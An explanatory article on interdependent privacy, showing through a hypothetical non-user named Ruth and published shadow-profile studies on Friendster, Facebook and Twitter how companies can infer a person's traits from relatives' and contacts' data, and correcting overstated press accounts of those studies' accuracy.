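# Why individual opt-out fails against AI inference from other people's data

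## What an opt-out controls and what it leaves open

Interdependent privacy means that one person's privacy depends on what other people do with data. Most privacy rules and settings menus treat personal data as a matter for each individual to decide. A company announces what it wants to collect, and each person accepts or refuses. A person opts out by refusing the collection or use of data about them, or by withdrawing permission later. Under an opt-in, the company has to ask first, and silence counts as a no. Opt-outs apply to the data a person supplies, and have much less effect on what a company can infer about that person from data that relatives, friends and strangers supplied.

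Suppose a woman named Ruth has never had an account with Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, rejects every cookie banner, and has set her phone to stop apps from tracking her. She is a non-participant, meaning someone who gave a system no data, either by never joining or by opting out. Meta, which owns all three services, may still hold her name, mobile number and email address. When a Facebook, Messenger or Instagram user switches on contact uploading, Meta copies the names, numbers and email addresses in that user's phone to its servers every day, including those of people without an account. If Ruth's sister, her dentist and a former colleague have all switched it on, her number is in three uploads, and anyone who compares them can see that these three people know her.

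Meta says it uses such data to suggest friends, invite non-users to join, suggest Ruth as a friend if she ever signs up, investigate suspicious activity and count people accurately. It doesn't list predicting a non-user's religion or health. Meta's notice is therefore good evidence that the company holds a partial record of whom Ruth knows, but it provides no evidence that Meta uses that record to draw conclusions about her.

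Ruth also appears in other people's posts. Under Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company develops its AI on public content that "you or others create or share". PolitiFact explained in November 2025 that if someone names a non-user in the caption of a public picture, Meta could train its AI on both the picture and the caption.

In all of these cases, somebody disclosed a fact about Ruth. A company can also use attribute inference, which means predicting a fact about a person, such as religion or illness, that the person did not disclose to the system. It can base the prediction on people tied to Ruth or on strangers who resemble her. Together with disclosure, that makes three ways around an opt-out, and opting out can limit some more than others.

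### Facts that other people hand over

Much personal data concerns several people at once, and any one of them can release it. *A Survey on Interdependent Privacy* (Humbert, Trubert and Huguenin, 2019) retells the case of Benjamin Mako Hill, who ran his own email server for 15 years and then realised that Google had most of his email anyway, because the people he wrote to used Gmail. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the Cambridge Analytica affair, when people who took a paid survey on Facebook gave the firm their own information and, through Facebook's settings for apps, their friends' too.

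*If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (Harkous and Aberer, 2017) estimates how much access apps gain through collaborators on Google Drive, where an app that can read all of one person's files can also read whatever colleagues have shared with that person. The measure adds up the fraction of a user's files that each app company can read, so one company that can read everything contributes 1. Among 183 users, the median score was 1.00 from users' own apps and 1.39 from their collaborators' apps. For users who shared at least 60% of their files, the collaborators' score was 523% higher than the users' own. These results are partly simulated, because Harkous and Aberer did not know which apps the collaborators used and assigned each collaborator the apps of a randomly chosen user in the sample.

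People also seem to value other people's data less than their own. In an experiment that Penn State described, people valued their own profile data at $2.31 and their friends' data at $1.56 when an app did not need the friends' data. When the app did need it, the value they put on their friends' data fell to 98 cents.

Often nobody makes any decision about Ruth. A neighbour's video doorbell films her as she walks past. Liu, Acs and Biczók (2025), in *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes*, read the privacy policies of 20 doorbell and camera products and found that the vendors who acknowledge passers-by do so only in disclaimers that shift responsibility to the device's owner. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that takes notes at a meeting where some of the speakers never agreed to it. Futurism reported that users who opt in to a Meta feature for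 their phone's camera roll agree to let its AI analyse photos they have not posted, including facial features, and Ruth could be in some of those photos.

How much leaks this way depends on the service's design. In a 2021 version of its notice, WhatsApp told non-users that it uploads only the phone numbers in an address book, not names or email addresses. Some opt-outs also cover data that other people supplied. Gizmodo's *Don't Use Facebook?* (2022) describes a tool that lets non-users have Meta delete their contact details and stop collecting them. Ruth has to enter the number she wants deleted, and Meta presumably has to keep some trace of it to recognise it in later uploads. Meta also reserves the right to keep contact details after an erasure request, for legal or security reasons among others.

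An objection to AI training seems to cover less. According to a copy of Meta's objection form posted on a personal website, the company may still process information about people who object or who never used its products, for example if they appear in a photo that someone else shared publicly.

### Prediction from the people tied to her

Suppose Ruth's sister sends a saliva sample to a genealogy company and Ruth never does. Because the sisters inherited their DNA from the same parents, anyone who sees the sister's results can learn something about Ruth's genome, even though nobody has released it. Humbert and colleagues describe how researchers model this by representing the family as a network in which each person's genome depends only on the parents' genomes. The researchers then use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities for one relative when another's results come in.

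Location works similarly. If an observer learns that two people are together, and one of them shares a position, the observer knows where both are. Friendship is weaker evidence than either of these, but it still counts because friends tend to be alike.

The genealogy company asked the sister for permission and had no reason to ask Ruth. Natalie Ram notes in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, that American police now routinely search genealogy databases for users' distant relatives who may have committed crimes. Someone who has never heard of the company can become a suspect because a cousin used it to research the family tree.

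### Prediction from strangers who resemble her

A model can also learn a pattern from people who have no link to Ruth and apply it to the little that is visible about her. Insurers have long done this. Ruth's car insurer knows her age, address and car, and sets her price based on the claims of other drivers who share those characteristics.

A person may reveal very little online. *From Defense to Advocacy* (Wei, Carney and colleagues, 2026) lists typing rhythm, word choice and location patterns as data points that look harmless individually but can reveal sensitive facts in combination. It also repeats the much-told story that Target sent a customer coupons for maternity products before her family knew she was pregnant. She had supplied her own purchase data, but Target could only have learned what it meant from other customers' purchases.

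A model can learn a pattern from data that doesn't identify the people it came from. Meta says that the data it uses to train its AI may include group-level statistics and de-identified aggregates. An individual can withdraw almost nothing from such data, but a pattern that a model learned from it would apply to Ruth as well as to anyone else.

Accuracy figures for predictions of this kind can easily mislead unless they are compared with the base rate, the share of a population that has the attribute. If 70% of Ruth's town is Catholic, a program that answers "Catholic" for everyone will be right 70% of the time without using any information about individual residents. A model with 72% accuracy in that town does only slightly better.

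### The consent model and its critics

The opt-out rests on a definition of privacy as individual control. Humbert and colleagues quote Alan Westin's version as the standard one, which is the right to manage information about oneself and to decide when, how and to what extent it reaches others. The notice-and-consent model turns this into a procedure in which the company gives an explanation and the person agrees or declines. Wei and colleagues argue that laws built on this procedure concentrate on the moment of collection and govern later inferences only weakly, though they add that the laws do not neglect inference altogether.

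Biczók and Chia (2013) gave the problem its present name in *Interdependent Privacy*. Their case was the Facebook user who installs an app and so gives its developer access to friends' data. Bloustein had already written about "group privacy" in 1978, and danah boyd about "networked privacy" in 2012. Humbert and colleagues counted seven terms for roughly the same thing, and by mapping citations among 93 articles they found four research communities that worked largely separately. Since 2013, the meaning of "interdependent privacy" has widened from data that friends hand over to data that merely correlate with someone else's, such as relatives' genomes.

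Economists call a transaction's effect on people outside it an externality. A data externality is the effect of one person's data sharing on others who had no part in the decision. The effect can be welcome or unwelcome. The sister's saliva sample, for example, might warn Ruth of an inherited disease.

Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, distinguish three bases for an inference about someone: her ties to other people, her similarity to them, and her difference from them. The address books and emails fall under ties. So does the doorbell footage, which resembles what they call "bycatch", information about one person that a device or an investigator foreseeably picks up while recording another. Car insurance falls under similarity. Guessing Ruth's religion from her friends' religion involves both ties and similarity, because the observer must know who her friends are and then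 assume that she is like them. Barocas and Levy put "the company you keep" under similarity.

Inference from difference matches none of the three routes, and it is especially awkward for anyone who opts out. An observer who has data on nearly everybody can find a person by elimination, notice her because she departs from the normal pattern, or draw a negative conclusion from her silence. Ram's example in Jotwell is the US National Security Agency, which has treated encryption alone as a reason to keep and analyse a message. If most people accept tracking, Ruth's refusal reveals a little about her, and the harder she works at refusing, the more she may stand out. Barocas and Levy see little that one person can do about this. They would restrict mass collection, since an observer can detect difference only by comparison with many other people's data.

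### What changes when one person withdraws

An opt-out is still useful. If the company honours it, it removes the person's own record, which is often the best evidence about her. Ruth's search history or a log of where her phone has been reveals more about her than her sister's uploads can. Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* states that the company processes personal information "whether or not you have an account", and Meta also receives reports from advertisers and other businesses about what people do on other sites and apps. Refusing tracking can cut off that flow of data, which may be the largest one for someone like Ruth.

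An opt-out controls only how much a system's estimate of a person changes when that person withdraws their data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the adults in Ruth's region smoke and an insurer wants to know whether she does. With no other information, it should estimate a 30% chance. A model that uses her neighbourhood and what her sister and friends have posted raises the estimate to 60%. Adding Ruth's own supermarket record, which shows cigarettes most weeks, raises it to 95%. If she withdraws the record, the estimate drops back to 60%, so her opt-out controls those 35 points. The 30 points between the base rate and 60% came from other people, and she cannot withdraw them.

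Let A be the attribute, R Ruth's own record and O everybody else's data. Withdrawing her record changes the estimate from P(A | O, R), the probability of A given both O and R, to P(A | O). To escape inference altogether, she would need the estimate to return to P(A), the base rate. The comparison holds O fixed, including any traces of Ruth it already contains.

Opting out can also leave Ruth worse off. If she has never smoked, her shopping record might have lowered the 60% estimate to 5%. Without that record, the estimate is based on her friends' habits.

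A small change on this test can mean two opposite things. Her friends' data may already have raised the estimate to 94%, so her own record adds almost nothing and her refusal comes too late. Or neither her data nor anyone else's carries any information about smoking, so the estimate stays at the 30% base rate and there was nothing to protect. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the estimate's distance from the base rate as well as the change. That distance depends on how much the data from a person's contacts reveals.

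## How a model predicts a person from their friends and contacts

To predict something about Ruth from her contacts, a company would first turn the uploaded address books into a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node stands for a person, and each edge joins two people who know each other. Members of the service get a node when they sign up. Ruth gets one the first time somebody uploads her number, and an edge joins her to each person who uploads it. Her sister, her dentist and her former colleague have all uploaded it, so her node has three neighbours.

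Hashing a non-user's phone number doesn't remove that person's node from the graph. WhatsApp tells non-users that it discards their numbers within seconds and stores only a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same number. It also keeps a list linking each hash to the users who uploaded the number, and those links are the graph's edges. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar arrangement for people without a ChatGPT account whose friends import their contacts. Both companies say they use the hashes to help people find contacts who join, and neither mentions predicting anything about non-users. Edges can also come from message patterns. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) notes that the operator of an encrypted messaging service can use these patterns to build a graph of its users without reading any messages.

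### From a node to a prediction

In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) used data from Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, to test how well the service could have predicted people's sexual orientation. They call such a prediction a shadow profile, which is partial if the person is a user who withheld the information and full if the person has no account.

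They began by describing every user through the people nearby in the graph, with direct friends at distance 1, friends of friends at distance 2, and their friends at distance 3. At each distance, they counted the people of each gender, relationship status, romantic interest and sexual orientation, and took the average age. They added a second set of counts for direct friends, weighting each friend in proportion to the number of friends the two people share. Ruth's sister, who knows many of the same people as Ruth, would count for more than Ruth's dentist. For non-users they left out distance 3 because the computation was too heavy.

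These numbers are the classifier's inputs, called features. Sarigol and colleagues used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort people by a series of yes-or-no tests and then vote. They trained it on users whose orientation they knew, so that it learned which combinations of counts go with which orientation. Then they computed the same counts for each non-user's node and ran the trained classifier on them. A service doesn't have the age or gender of a non-user like Ruth, so they also removed the users' own age and gender from the training features.

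### Homophily and what five friends reveal

The counts are useful mainly because connected people tend to be alike, which sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed decades of research and found that race and ethnicity create the strongest divides in people's networks, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. Among Americans in one national survey who named at least two people with whom they discussed important matters, only 8% named someone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would produce.

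Friends tend to be alike, a pattern called homophily. They may have chosen each other because they were similar, grown more alike once they were friends, or met through a school or workplace that brings similar people together. The cause hardly matters for prediction as long as the pattern holds.

In a town that is 90% Catholic, most people's friends are Catholic, including the friends of people who are not. McPherson and colleagues call the similarity that comes from group sizes alone baseline homophily, and any similarity beyond it inbreeding homophily. Only inbreeding homophily helps a model tell a Catholic from a non-Catholic. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) defines the homophily ratio, a common measure, as the share of all edges that join two people with the same label. This ratio can be high even when there is no inbreeding homophily. If 10% of people have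 an attribute and friendships form at random, 82% of edges will still join people who match (0.9² + 0.1²), because nearly all of those pairs lack the attribute.

A service can use Bayes' theorem and homophily to estimate a person's traits from those of their friends. In an invented example, 10% of the adults in Ruth's region are Baptists. A Baptist's friend has a 40% chance of being a Baptist, and anyone else's friend has an 8% chance. The service knows the religion of five of Ruth's friends, three of whom are Baptists.

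Each Baptist friend is 0.4/0.08 = 5 times as likely if Ruth is a Baptist as if she is not. Each friend who isn't a Baptist is 0.6/0.92, or about 0.65, times as likely. Multiplying the five factors gives the likelihood ratio:

5 × 5 × 5 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 53

The odds before looking at her friends are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. Multiplying by 53 gives odds of about 5.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 86%. The same calculation for every possible number of Baptist friends gives these estimates:

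| Baptists among five friends | Likelihood ratio | Estimate for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 44% |
| 3 | 53 | 86% |
| 4 | 408 | 98% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 99.7% |

If one of the five friends is a Baptist, the estimate stays close to the base rate. If none is, it falls from 10% to about 1.3%, so the absence of an attribute among friends is also evidence. If a friend were equally likely to be a Baptist whether or not the person is one, every factor would be 1 and the friends would not change the estimate.

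The 86% estimate depends on the five friends' religions being independent of one another once Ruth's own is fixed. If the three Baptists were a mother and her two sons who always share a religion, they would count as only one piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio would then fall to 5 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 2.1, and the estimate would fall to 19%.

Much weaker dependence also lowers the estimate a lot. If there is only a 10% chance that the three move together like that, and they are otherwise independent, the estimate is 35%. The original evidence was strong mostly because someone who isn't a Baptist would have three independent Baptists in those places only about once in 2,000 cases. Having three Baptists from one family is far less unusual. This problem is likely to be common, because friends who are alike often know each other. McPherson and colleagues report that people's confidants are much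 more likely to know each other if they are of the same race.

*Privacy in Social Media* (2018), a survey of the field, describes one way to model these dependencies with a Bayesian network built from a person's social neighbours, but notes that the method cannot handle the millions of users on a large service. A trained classifier avoids the multiplication by learning from users how often people with three Baptist friends out of five are Baptists themselves, whether or not those friends know each other. This average will still be too high for Ruth if her three Baptist friends are a family.

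### Label propagation and graph neural networks

Label propagation makes use of friends who hide an attribute, whereas counting friends' attributes leaves them out. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) describes a standard version. The input is a graph in which some people have a known label, 1 if they have the attribute and 0 if they don't. These known values stay fixed. Everyone else's value is repeatedly set to the average of their neighbours' values until the values stop changing.

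Suppose Ruth's sister is a Baptist, her dentist is not, and her former colleague hides their religion. If Baptists count as 1 and others as 0, the sister and dentist alone would give Ruth a value of 0.5. But the colleague has two other contacts, both Baptists, and the model sets the colleague's value to the average of theirs and Ruth's. Ruth's value is in turn the average of her three contacts' values. Repeating these averages until they stop changing gives 0.875 for the colleague and 0.625 for Ruth. The colleague's contacts therefore raise the prediction for Ruth even though the colleague disclosed nothing.

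Zhu and colleagues interpret the output as the result of a random walk. A walker starts at Ruth's node and keeps moving to a random neighbour until reaching somebody with a known label. Ruth's value is the probability that this person has the attribute. It is not the probability that Ruth has it, because the calculation ignores the base rate. When Zhu and colleagues used the raw values to tell handwritten 1s from 2s, most of the images were classified as 1s. The ranking of the images was still useful, and accuracy improved greatly once the researchers rescaled the values to match the known proportions of 1s and 2s.

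Label propagation passes a single number between neighbours, whereas a graph neural network passes a list of numbers and learns how to use it. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) describes a version in which each node starts with a list of features, such as words from a profile or the number of edges it has. The network draws a sample of the node's neighbours, combines their lists into one (by averaging, for instance), and joins the result to the node's own list. It then multiplies the joined list by a table of learned weights and applies a simple function to produce a new list for the node. After one round, Ruth's list reflects her contacts. After a second, it also reflects her contacts' contacts, whose information reached her contacts' lists in the first round.

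The final list summarizes the person's surroundings in the network, and a last step turns it into a probability for each label. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the known labels.

Older methods learned a separate summary for each node in a fixed graph, so adding a node required more training. Hamilton and colleagues learn a procedure for producing summaries that also works on nodes absent during training. They tested it on academic papers, Reddit posts and proteins. It could also work for a non-user whose number has just appeared in an uploaded contact list. Ruth has no profile, but the model can count her node's edges and take the rest of its input from her neighbours' lists.

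A company may not need such an elaborate model. *Combining Label Propagation and Simple Models Out-performs Graph Neural Networks* (2020) found that plain label propagation, which ignores features, does surprisingly well on a number of benchmarks. Researchers still test privacy defences with the simplest attack, a majority vote among neighbours. In *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (2026), that vote was right more than 90% of the time on an unprotected version of Cora, a graph of scientific papers joined by citations. It was close to random guessing once the neighbours' features contained enough random noise. Papers tend to cite others on the same subject, and friendships seldom follow such a regular pattern, so the vote may be less accurate for people.

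### Links between two people who never joined

A service can also predict whether two non-users know each other. *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* (Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that uses only the links among members and the contacts they upload.

Tom, like Ruth, has no account. Ruth is in the address books of her sister, her dentist and her colleague. Tom is in those of the sister, the colleague and a neighbour. Two of the four members who know Ruth or Tom know both, so their overlap, called the Jaccard coefficient, is 2/4 = 0.5. Horvát and colleagues also divide the number of shared contacts by the smaller and by the larger of the two people's contact counts, so that someone in hundreds of address books doesn't seem close to everybody.

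Other features describe the members between Ruth and Tom. If the people who know Ruth and the people who know Tom also know each other, they probably move in the same circle, so the method counts the edges among those members. It also counts the paths of exactly three edges, such as Ruth to dentist to neighbour to Tom. For the members Ruth and Tom share, it uses how often their contacts know each other and how many contacts they have, since a dentist with 800 patients in their phone connects many strangers.

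The method learns which values of these features indicate acquaintance from pairs already known to be acquainted or not. Horvát and colleagues took Facebook friendship networks from five American universities, treated some students as non-members and hid the friendships between them. They trained a random forest on four universities and tested it on the fifth. Because most pairs of people don't know each other, the researchers gave each tree equal numbers of acquainted and unacquainted pairs. The forest scores every pair and predicts that those above a chosen threshold know each other.

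The method can only make predictions for pairs of non-members who share at least one member contact, and it relies on non-members socializing in the same way as members. Patterns learned from one network also transfer badly to networks with different structures. A random forest trained on Caltech's network, the smallest and most tightly knit of the five, gave the worst predictions for the others.

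Newer work uses graph neural networks for the same purpose. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) includes a model by Hamilton and colleagues that can learn to give nearby nodes similar summaries, so if two nodes have similar summaries, that suggests a link between them.

### Where the prediction breaks

The most basic cause of failure is weak homophily. With different invented numbers, a friend might be a Baptist with probability 0.12 if Ruth is one and 0.10 if she isn't. That difference would easily be statistically significant in a network of a million people, but three Baptists among her five friends would raise the estimated probability that Ruth is one only from 10% to about 15%.

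In *To join or not to join*, Zheleva and Getoor (2009) found that a vote among friends barely helped predict a user's country on the photo site Flickr. The vote was right 28.4% of the time, compared with 27.7% for always guessing the most common country. It also does badly in the small made-up network they use to explain it, where it gets one hidden profile right and another wrong and can't decide about a third.

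A model can sometimes predict a trait from a person's friends even when friends don't tend to share it. *Predicting Attributes of Nodes Using Network Structure* (2019) describes a student network in which friends tended to have the same field of study but opposite genders. Guessing a student's gender from the majority of their friends would do worse than chance there, but a trained classifier can learn to predict the opposite gender.

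Friends of friends can help predict a trait even if friends don't. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, studied Facebook networks at 97 American colleges and found only slight homophily by gender. But they also found what they call monophily: some students had friends who were overwhelmingly of one gender, which was not always the student's own. If nine in ten of the colleague's contacts are women, then Ruth, as one of those contacts, is probably a woman, whatever the colleague's gender. Methods that used friends of friends predicted gender considerably better than methods that used friends. This is one reason to count people at distance 2, as well as friends, when assessing what other people's data may reveal about someone.

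Having few known contacts also limits the estimate. With the original numbers and a single known friend, the estimate for Ruth is only 36% if the friend is a Baptist and 7% if not. A non-user who appears in nobody's uploads has no node in the network, so neither Sarigol and colleagues nor Horvát and colleagues could make predictions about such a person.

Rare attributes are hard to predict even with good evidence. The same likelihood ratio of 53 that raises a 10% base rate to 86% raises a 1% base rate to only 35%, and a 0.1% base rate to 5%. The classifier also has few examples of a rare group to learn from. Gay women were about 2% of the Friendster users with a stated orientation, and Sarigol and colleagues found that predictions of orientation for gay women outside the network did not improve significantly as the network grew.

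Linked people may not be alike. An address book contains plumbers, landlords and people its owner has not called in ten years. McPherson and colleagues found homophily even in casual contact, but it is stronger between people tied in more ways, such as neighbours who also work together. A bare phone number doesn't distinguish a cousin from a plumber, but a model can recover some of that difference by giving more weight to contacts who share friends with the owner.

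Finally, friends may withhold or misreport the facts that the method depends on. Altenburger and Ugander made the common assumption that people disclose at random. Suppose instead that half of all Baptists hide their religion and only a tenth of everyone else does. A model that ignores silent friends then misses evidence, because each of Ruth's friends is about twice as likely to be silent if she is a Baptist. If all five were silent, a model that used these rates would give her a 77% chance of being a Baptist. The rates are hard to learn, since the people who hide their religion are missing from the data.

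False answers weaken the evidence more predictably. If 5% of the friends who aren't Baptists list themselves as Baptists, three apparent Baptists among five give an estimate of 65% instead of 86%. Zhu and colleagues assume that known labels are correct. Where that is doubtful, they suggest putting the stated answer on an extra node attached to the person, so that the person's own value can move towards the neighbours' values.

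Other people's data can correct false information that a person gives about themselves. Zheleva and Getoor describe a Flickr user who claimed to be from all over the world. They concluded that the user was most likely from Mexico because the user belonged to a group named after a Mexican magazine.

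## What the shadow-profile experiments found

Checking a prediction about Ruth requires knowing the right answer, but she has told the service nothing. Most experiments on shadow profiles therefore use people who do have accounts. The researchers hide what these people disclosed, make a prediction as if the account holders had never joined, and compare it with the hidden data. The results apply to Ruth only as far as she resembles them.

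### Friendships between people outside the network

Horvát and colleagues treated some students in five university Facebook networks as non-members. Since nobody knows how people really decide to join, they tried five rules for choosing the members. Under one rule, all of the first member's friends join, then all of their friends, and so on. Under another, students join at random, whatever their friends do. They also varied the disclosure rate, the share of members who upload their whole address book.

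The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of true cases that a classifier finds against the share of false cases that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random pair of non-members who know each other than to a random pair who don't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

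*You are who knows you*, a companion paper by Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues, reports an AUC above 0.85 at four of the five universities whenever at least half of the students were members and at least 40% of members uploaded their contacts. This result held for every joining rule except the one that adds whole circles of friends at once. The fifth university, Caltech, was hard to predict from the other four.

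An AUC of 0.85 is less impressive when true cases are rare. At four of the universities, between one pair in 5,000 and one pair in 34 actually knew each other, depending on the settings. Suppose 100 pairs out of 10,000 do. At one threshold, a classifier with an AUC of about 0.85 might find 77 of them but also wrongly flag 2,277 (23%) of the other 9,900 pairs. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, would be 77%, but its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, would be only about 3%.

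A service that acts only on the highest scores can raise its precision, but it misses more true cases. Horvát and colleagues tested this by picking as many top-ranked pairs as there were real friendships. At three of the universities, over the same range of settings and under three of the joining rules, at least 40% of those pairs knew each other. Recall was also at least 40%, because the number of picks equaled the number of friendships. Random picks would have been right at most 3% of the time. The method finds hidden friendships, but as many as three in five of the pairs it names may be strangers.

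Predictions generally improved as more people joined and more members uploaded their contacts. A real service would also know its members' ages and locations and could see whom they message, none of which Horvát and colleagues used. But their "address books" were lists of Facebook friends, which are probably a better guide to somebody's social circle than phone contacts, which can include many old numbers.

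### Sexual orientation and marital status on Friendster

Friendster numbered its accounts in order of joining, so Sarigol and colleagues could use the real order instead of inventing a rule for who joins. They treated the earliest accounts as the network and later ones as still outside it. They used 3,431,335 public profiles from the first 20 million accounts, most of them American, with about 11 million friendships between them. They inferred users' orientation from their gender and the interests they had ticked, such as dating men. About a million users had stated a romantic interest in at least one gender.

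Partial shadow profiles concern users who withhold a fact. To test them, the researchers hid the sexual orientation of some of these million users and trained the classifier on the others. They varied the share of users whose orientation stayed visible (the disclosure rate) from 10% to 90%. Precision for gay women reached as much as 60%, against a base rate of 2%, but recall stayed between 2% and 4%. At 60% precision, the classifier would flag about 50 people for every 1,000 gay women, correctly identifying about 30 and missing the other 970.

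The technology site Techlicious wrongly reported that the researchers could predict non-members' sexual orientation "with 60 percent accuracy". The 60% figure applies only to one small group of members who withheld their orientation. The article also leaves out the classifier's low recall, so a reader would think that the method exposes most gay women. Even with low recall, the method can harm the 30 women it correctly identifies and the 20 other people it wrongly labels.

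Sarigol and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how much other people's disclosure matters. Kappa is 0 when predictions match the truth no more often than chance and 1 when they always match. They fitted a line to kappa as the disclosure rate rose and called its slope the privacy leak factor. It was 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men. Among men who keep quiet, raising the disclosure rate from 10% to 90% would therefore add about 0.19 to kappa for gay men and less than 0.02 for straight men.

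The full shadow profiles concern non-users like Ruth. The researchers varied the share of people who had joined and the share of members who uploaded their contacts (50%, 70% or 90%). Kappa rose with the size of the network, with a slope of 0.12 at the lowest disclosure rate and 0.16 at the highest. At those slopes, growth from 10% to 90% of the population would add roughly 0.1 to kappa, which has a maximum of 1. More uploading improved recall more than precision, because it let the classifier make predictions about more non-users.

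When 60% of people had joined and 90% of members shared contacts, the classifier was right for 52% of the non-users with at least one friend on the network. The classes combined gender with orientation, and straight men made up 47% of the users who had stated their orientation. If the non-users had the same mix, a program that always answered "straight man" would have been right almost as often. The classifier did better for non-users who had more friends on the network, especially if those friends were well connected. It also found gay men more often when more of their friends were gay. When about a tenth of their friends were gay, it found only 9% of them, though this was still above the base rate of about 4%.

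*Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Garcia, describes a second Friendster study, which he published in *Science Advances* in 2017. He added marital status and used a simpler method that inferred a non-user's likely trait directly from friends, without training a classifier. Performance increased with network size, disclosure rate, and the product of the two, so an extra person's disclosure reveals more about outsiders when the network is already large.

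Garcia kept his predictions weak and general and took care not to build an algorithm that others could use to profile people, according to *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, in Science News. He did not test how accurate such predictions could become. According to the same article, friends' information could also accurately predict a person's location and political affiliation. The Friendster study tested neither, and a year later Garcia still listed political views among the topics for future research.

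The evidence on sexual orientation is also narrow. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal*, a 2018 systematic review, found seven studies that predicted orientation from any kind of digital trace, two of them using Friendster data. Friendster's users began leaving in 2009, and what people disclose about themselves, and to whom, may have changed a good deal since.

### Location on Twitter

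Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018), in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, moved the test to a service that was still running. They drew 1,017 Twitter users at random and counted as their friends the 68,447 people those users had mentioned at least four times. For each of the 1,017, they kept only the friends who had joined earlier, to represent what Twitter could have known before that person had an account. They counted a friend as sharing contacts if the friend had ever posted from Twitter's iPhone or Android app, as more than 78% of the users had.

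The researchers predicted that each user lived in the most common city among the friends who shared contacts. For the 630 of 1,017 users whose true location they knew, half of the predictions were within 68.7 km, and 32% named the right city. When they used randomly chosen Twitter users instead of friends, the median error was 6,308.9 km and the city was almost never right. Methods that use a person's full Twitter data typically have errors of 28 to 57 km, so having no account protected people's location only a little.

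The random comparison is easy to beat because Twitter's users live all over the world, and a guess that got only the country right would remove thousands of kilometres of error. A harder test would compare guessing the friends' city with guessing the largest city in the person's own country. The 32% is more persuasive, since getting the city right takes more than knowing the country.

Garcia and colleagues also tried to predict the content of people's short Twitter biographies. They represented each biography as a pair of numbers and predicted a person's pair by averaging those of their friends. Over the whole sample, this did no better than averaging random users. It worked only for people with an above-average number of friends already on Twitter. Friends often live in the same place, but evidently they are much less alike in how they describe themselves.

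Location predictions tended to be more accurate for people with more friends sharing contacts, but the relation was weak. The correlation between the number of these friends and the prediction error was −0.155, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The share of friends who disclosed their contacts mattered even less. When only 10% did, the predictions were still far better than random.

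The friendships in this experiment came from tweets that the 1,017 users wrote after they joined. Garcia and colleagues assume that Twitter could have seen the same friendships earlier in uploaded address books. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic. People who talk a lot on Twitter may never have exchanged phone numbers, and a close relative may be in a user's address book but never appear in their tweets.

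### Predicting a person's words from other people's posts

The most quoted number in this field, 95%, comes from Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*. They studied about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most often, 13,905 accounts in all. They estimated how well the best possible method could guess the next word a person would post, and did not predict anybody's religion or orientation.

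They began with the entropy rate *h*, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about a person's next word given everything the person wrote before. Having *h* bits of uncertainty is like choosing at random among 2^*h* words. To estimate *h*, they went through a person's posts word by word and at each position found the shortest run of words that had not appeared earlier. If *N* is the number of words and Λᵢ is the length of that run at position *i*, then

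*h* ≈ *N* log₂ *N* / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ_N)

People who repeat themselves have long runs of repeated words and so a low *h*. Most users had an *h* near 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing each word from about 97 options, although a typical user's vocabulary has about 5,000 words.

A result called Fano's inequality converts *h* into Π, the largest share of next words that any method could guess correctly. For a vocabulary of *z* words, Π is the solution of

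*h* = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*z* − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the last is the uncertainty about which other word is correct if the guess is wrong. With *h* = 6.6 and *z* = 5,000, Π is about 54%. Bagrow and colleagues found an average of about 53% across their users.

They then repeated the calculation without the person's own posts, looking for each run of words in friends' earlier posts instead. With eight or nine friends, the limit was about the same as with the person's own posts. Fitting a curve to the results and extending it to an unlimited number of friends gave a limit of 60.8% for friends alone and 64.0% for the friends and the person together. The 95% is the ratio of these two extrapolated limits, not a result for eight or nine friends, although summaries often combine the two findings.

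As a baseline, Bagrow and colleagues replaced the friends' posts with those of other people's friends, or with random posts from the same hours, and the limit was 51.2%. Strangers' posts are this useful because much of what anyone writes is common English or talk about the day's news. The calculation that gives 95% for friends gives 80% for strangers (51.2 divided by 64.0), so it seems fairer to count only the 12.8 points above the strangers' level. Friends' posts account for 9.6 of those points, or 75%, and the person's own posts account for the rest.

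That is still a large share, but it concerns words, and correctly guessing "the" after "in" reveals nothing about the writer's health. The trade site Netimperative nevertheless reported that friends' data could produce "a 95% accurate profile of non-users". Nobody measured a profile, and the 95% is a share of an upper limit that no existing program is guaranteed to reach.

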